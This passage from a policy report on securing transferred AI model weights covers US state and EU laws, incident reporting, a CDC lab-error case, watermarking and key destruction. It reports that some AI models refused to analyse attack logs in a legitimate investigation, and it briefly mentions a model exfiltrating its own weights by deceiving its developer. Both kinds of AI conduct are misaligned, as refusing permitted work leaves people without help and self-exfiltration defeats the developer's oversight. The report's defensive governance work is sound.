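| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | A similar public framework | An independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Documents and information that the European Commission requests | The Commission or experts it appoints, but with no fixed schedule |

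The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their security practices. They may not make materially false statements about whether they comply, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A prosecutor can therefore act if evidence of a lie emerges. But developers may remove details from the published framework to protect their security or trade secrets, so outsiders may see very little about where copies of the weights are. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53.

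Neither law requires the annual independent audits that Illinois has introduced (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its duties, including the audit, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

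Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift away from relying on developers' own documents and reports. The shift is important, but its value for custody will depend on what the auditors examine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer hires an independent third party to audit its compliance. An auditor could therefore confirm that staff followed the company's framework without learning whether the framework would stop a theft. If the framework promises only to "maintain an inventory of weights", a poor inventory might pass. A developer that wanted a stronger audit could write the five tests into its framework to give the auditor something specific to check.

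The security provision is also poorly suited to transfers. An earlier version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, required the framework to cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Like developers' own safety policies, this wording doesn't cover a delivery the developer has approved. A careful auditor might still ask what stops the recipient from passing the copy on, but the provision doesn't require a visit to the recipient.

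Illinois also strengthened the internal channels for staff to report problems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This could help auditors a good deal, because an engineer who knows that colleagues disconnected a disc before a search can expose a deception the search would miss. But the report has to reach someone willing to act on it.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

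The Commission could ask a developer for its registry of copies and fine it for supplying misleading information. It is less clear whether officials could search the developer's data centre to check that the registry is complete. The AI Act's provisions on evaluating general-purpose models do not mention entering buildings, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act expressly lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The Commission might get much of this evidence by asking for technical access to storage systems, but a developer could dispute whether access to a model includes access to every disk that might hold a copy.

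All four laws place their main duties on developers. A bank or cloud company does not have to accept an Illinois audit just because it holds somebody else's model, and a state auditor would be unlikely to get into a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. For most recipients, the sender's right to inspect has to come from the transfer agreement. The agreement should name the tests, allow some of them without notice and let the inspector report failures directly to both parties' senior management. It should also let the sender withhold the next version of the model if the recipient refuses a test.

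## Responding to a lost copy and ending custody

The transfer agreement should list events that staff must report before they know the cause, such as an inspection or monthly reconciliation finding a copy that nobody can explain. The engineers responsible will want to investigate before they tell anyone, because most such copies have an innocent explanation, such as a backup that someone forgot to register, and a false alarm is embarrassing. But if somebody is stealing the model, the delay gives the thief more time. The suggested deadlines run from the moment any member of staff notices the problem.

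| Event | What counts | Tell the other organisation within |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed leak | Readable weights are on a machine that neither organisation controls | 1 hour |
| Unauthorised decryption | A person or program without approval has obtained the key or the readable weights | 1 hour |
| Missing drive | A drive that has held the weights, even in encrypted form, is not where the registry lists it | 4 hours |
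| Unexplained copy | A file matches the model's hash and nobody can link it to an approval | 24 hours |
| Failed reconciliation | The two sides' records still disagree after staff have looked for clerical mistakes | 3 working days |

Of the five reportable events, a failed reconciliation can wait longest because most differences turn out to be clerical. All five are reportable even if no one is hurt. In 2014 a CDC team didn't report a mistake because it had seen no harm, and its superiors learned of it weeks late.

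### The H5N1 shipment

CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) traces the mistake to January 17, when a scientist in one of the agency's flu laboratories worked with two kinds of bird flu on the same morning and some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture. H5N1 is a select agent that is deadly to poultry and can be very dangerous to people, while H9N2 is not a select agent and causes only mild disease in poultry.

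On March 12 CDC sent a sample of that culture to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory in Athens, Georgia, under an ordinary permit for H9N2. Chickens there died, which H9N2 should not have caused. The poultry laboratory tested the material, found H5N1 and told the leader of the CDC team on May 23.

The team confirmed the contamination that day, but its leader told nobody higher up. The leader reasoned that there had been no release to report, because both laboratories had handled the virus under containment strict enough for H5N1. A second CDC team still had the culture and learned of the problem only on June 23, when it asked about its own odd results. The branch chief also found out that day. The division's director heard on July 2 and met everyone involved on July 8, the first date they were all available. CDC's senior leaders and the Federal Select Agent Program heard on July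 9, 47 days after the call from the poultry laboratory.

There were no known infections, and CDC accounted for every vial. The team leader had some excuse for not reporting the unauthorised transfer immediately, because federal guidance did not list such transfers among the events to report, and CDC's own notification charts covered only exposures, injuries and illness. CDC still concluded that sound judgement required an immediate report to a supervisor.

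The recipient found this error by noticing that the material behaved wrongly. A recipient of weights could likewise be the first to notice that the sender has delivered the wrong version, so both sides should have a duty to report.

### The first hours

Each organisation should have someone on call at all times who can act without waiting for a meeting. The sender's on-call officer should first stop key renewal for the affected copy. The model will then stop when its current permission ends, or sooner if the agreement allows it. This stops a thief who has only an encrypted file or is using the recipient's machines, but not one who has already taken readable weights. It also cuts off the recipient's honest users. Usually nobody knows in the first hour which kind of theft has happened, so stopping renewal is the better choice unless patients or soldiers depend on the model.

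The recipient should cut the outgoing network links at the same time, because a theft may still be under way. At one megabyte per second, a thief who started six hours ago has taken about 22 gigabytes, or 2% of a one-terabyte model.

Staff next need to preserve the logs, including door records, by suspending any automatic deletion and copying them to a place the site's administrators can't alter. CDC's investigators had no laboratory notes, and the scientist could not remember the details, but the electronic locks and the sign-out sheet showed that the scientist had left 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, although the proper procedure takes at least 90. A running machine's memory can also contain evidence that disappears when the machine is switched off. A saved copy of that memory may contain the weights and the key, so staff need to register and guard it as another copy.

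After readable weights are stolen, logs can show when the theft began, how much data left and perhaps where it went. The sender can use this to tell whether the thief has a working model, but not to get the weights back.

The sender should then warn every other custodian, since an intruder who found a flaw in one recipient's software can try it on the others. CDC's second team kept its contaminated culture for a month because nobody warned it. A more recent case followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the weekend of July 11, 2026. OpenAI took ten days to tell the company that OpenAI's models were behind the attack, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). The attack is not known to have involved the theft of weights. James also reported that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging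 Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. A custodian that plans to use AI in an investigation should test beforehand whether the model will do the work.

Investigators also have to identify the copy. They can usually determine its version from its hash, and the registry will list who held that version. If several recipients held identical files, investigators can't use the hash to determine which of them lost the copy.

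Police can seize a server or question a suspect, which may recover the only stolen copy if they act before the thief shares it. Once it has been shared, the authorities mainly help other people prepare. Cloud companies can look for customers running the stolen model, although a search by hash will miss a copy if even one weight has been changed. If the model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can speed up their repairs. Takedown notices make a public copy harder to find but, as in the LLaMA leak, don't remove copies people have already saved.

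### Whether a theft without injury must be reported

Three American states have set deadlines for reporting what their laws call critical safety incidents. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Place | In force | Deadline | When the clock starts | Must a theft of weights cause injury? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Yes |
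| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | A finding, or a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | Yes |
| Illinois | January 2027 | 72 hours | A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Yes |
| EU code | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Apparently not |

Under the state laws, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer that finds a stolen copy of its model on someone else's server therefore does not normally have to report the theft under these laws until it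 causes death or injury.

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That does not close the gap, because the shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft without injury usually isn't one. One narrow exception is harm from a catastrophe, which each law covers and which can include more than $1 billion in property damage. The other is when a model gets its own weights out by deceiving its developer. The deception may count without any injury if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

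New York's original rule was broader. The version the governor signed in December 2025 listed theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights as examples of reportable incidents, according to the National Law Review. Reporting required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not an actual injury. A 2026 amendment replaced this with the injury test. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

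There is a reasonable case for the narrower rule. Unauthorised access could mean only that an engineer opened the wrong folder, and an office that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. But a law could exclude trivial cases by requiring a report only when readable weights may have left their custodians' control. The narrower rule also has the same weakness as CDC's notification charts had. If officials learn of a theft only after an injury, they cannot warn anyone beforehand, and the developer may never connect the injury to the stolen model.

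The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is stricter. It requires an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. Its definition of theft covers access by an unauthorised actor and does not mention harm. Reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

A company could still argue that a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone is not a serious incident. The code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on that definition, but the draft does not cover general-purpose models. The company's reading is hard to reconcile with a five-day deadline written partly for stolen weights, and a cautious signatory would report within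 that time.

A developer that hasn't signed the code must follow only the Act's instruction to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Signatories must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, a developer can resolve an incident by correcting what it can and reducing the remaining risk, so it may close the case while the stolen copy is still in use.

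All of these duties fall on developers. If a recipient searches for a missing drive for three weeks before calling the sender, the sender's 72 hours may start only after those three weeks. The reporting provisions also don't require a developer to warn its other custodians. The transfer agreement has to cover both the recipient's delay and the warning to other custodians.

No theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has been publicly confirmed. That is only weak evidence that none took place, since a theft can go unnoticed and the victim may not have to report it. Future official figures will not help much, because they will be anonymous totals that leave out most thefts without injury. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

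### Marking each recipient's copy

The best-known leak by a customer happened in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. Mistral did not publicly explain the watermark or say whether it had identified the customer. Within weeks, hobbyists had converted the files back to a larger format and merged them with other models.

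A sender can mark each recipient's copy slightly differently. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues proposed a way to do this with little computation. Reordering the units inside a layer of a neural network doesn't change the model's answers, as long as the connections to the next layer change to match. The sender gives each recipient a different order and records it. If a copy leaks, the sender compares it with the original to find out which recipient's order it has. In the researchers' tests, the mark survived compression and further training, because both change the values of the weights much more than their arrangement. But a thief who knows about the mark can erase it by shuffling the units again, without making the model worse.

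Other marks are in the model's behaviour. In 2024 Xu and colleagues trained models to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, and the response survived further training on ordinary data. The sender can check for this kind of mark even if the thief offers the model only through a website. In 2025 Nasery and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to give particular answers to 24,576 secret prompts without making it noticeably less useful. With that many, the sender can give each recipient's copy a different set and still have thousands in reserve.

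These tests mostly measured accidental damage, and deliberate removal is harder for a mark to survive. Later in 2025, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent schemes and evaded all of them while keeping the models useful. A mark is therefore more likely to identify a careless employee than a well-prepared thief. Two recipients can also compare their copies, look for the differences and remove them.

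A partly damaged mark can point to the wrong recipient. Suppose each of 50 recipients has a random 128-bit mark. If compression flips 10% of the bits, the leaked copy still matches the right recipient's mark in about 115 places. It would match an innocent recipient's mark in about 64 places by chance, give or take six, so the sender can clearly identify the source. If heavy retraining flips 40% of the bits, the right recipient's mark matches in only about 77 places. Each innocent recipient has about a 1.4% chance of matching at least that well, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 49 does. The sender should decide how strong a match must be before examining the leaked copy, and treat anything weaker as a lead for investigators.

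Marking complicates the rest of the custody system because every marked copy has its own hash. The approval therefore has to list each recipient's marked copy, rather than one hash for the tested version, and include evidence that the marking changed nothing important. A strong match identifies the recipient whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it. An employee may have uploaded it, or an intruder may have stolen it, and the recipient's logs offer the best chance of finding out which.

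### Closing custody as planned

Most transfers will probably end because a contract expires or a newer model replaces the old one. The two sides first do a final reconciliation while the keys still work, since staff may need to decrypt a file to identify it. They then stop the model and delete every copy they have found.

Ordinary deletion is unreliable. It often removes only a file's entry in the disc's index and leaves the data in place until something else overwrites it. Solid-state drives also keep spare areas that normal software can't reach, so even overwriting can miss part of a file. Some backups may be locked against deletion for weeks. Above all, the sender usually has to take the recipient's word that the deletion happened.

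Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including locked backups and forgotten drives. A 32-byte key is also far less data to find and erase than a terabyte of weights. A thief who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to guess the key. A sender that runs the key broker can destroy the key without relying on the recipient's promise. Because the sender encrypted each transfer with a new key, its own original and the other recipients' copies still work.

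The US standards agency NIST accepts key destruction as a way to wipe storage, but warns against relying on it if the data was on the device before encryption began or if copies of the key may exist elsewhere. The sender must therefore account for every copy of the key, including backups, and witnesses should watch the destruction. Asking the broker for the key afterwards is a useful check, but a refusal doesn't prove the key is gone, because the broker may only have blocked the request. On an isolated network such as Venado's, the broker is inside the network, so the sender would need a witness with security clearance there.

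Deleting the weights and destroying the keys don't affect a readable copy that the recipient doesn't know about. If an engineer saved the decrypted weights to a private drive a year earlier, the recipient can't find that file to delete it, and the file can be read without a key. That copy had to be prevented in advance, by hardware that never let the engineer read the weights or by a link too slow to carry them out.

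Derivatives need separate treatment because a fine-tuned version may have its own key, and would then keep working after the original's key is destroyed. The registry should list each derivative, and the agreement should already say whether the recipient must delete it. If the recipient may keep an adapter or a student model, the closing papers should name it and its new custodian. Ending custody is easier if the broker that issues the original's key also issues the derivatives' keys from the beginning, because the sender can then revoke them all together.

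The recipient then signs a certificate of closure. As with the transfer agreement, the person who runs the machines should sign it too. The certificate should list each copy by its registry entry, with the method of deletion, the date and the person responsible. It should also identify the keys, describe how staff searched for other copies, and give a date for any backup still awaiting deletion. The CDC flu team's case shows why these details matter. The team had planned to send the contaminated culture to a children's hospital in Tennessee and never did, but investigators found no record that anyone had destroyed the material.

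The certificate should state which systems staff searched and which copies they deleted. It should not state that no copies remain, because nobody can honestly sign that claim, and Dugway's death certificates show how much harm can come from certifying more than a test can support. Both sides should keep the registry and the logs after closure. The recipient should remain bound to report any copy that turns up later, with no penalty for an honest discovery, because an engineer who finds an old drive may not report it if they fear a fine.
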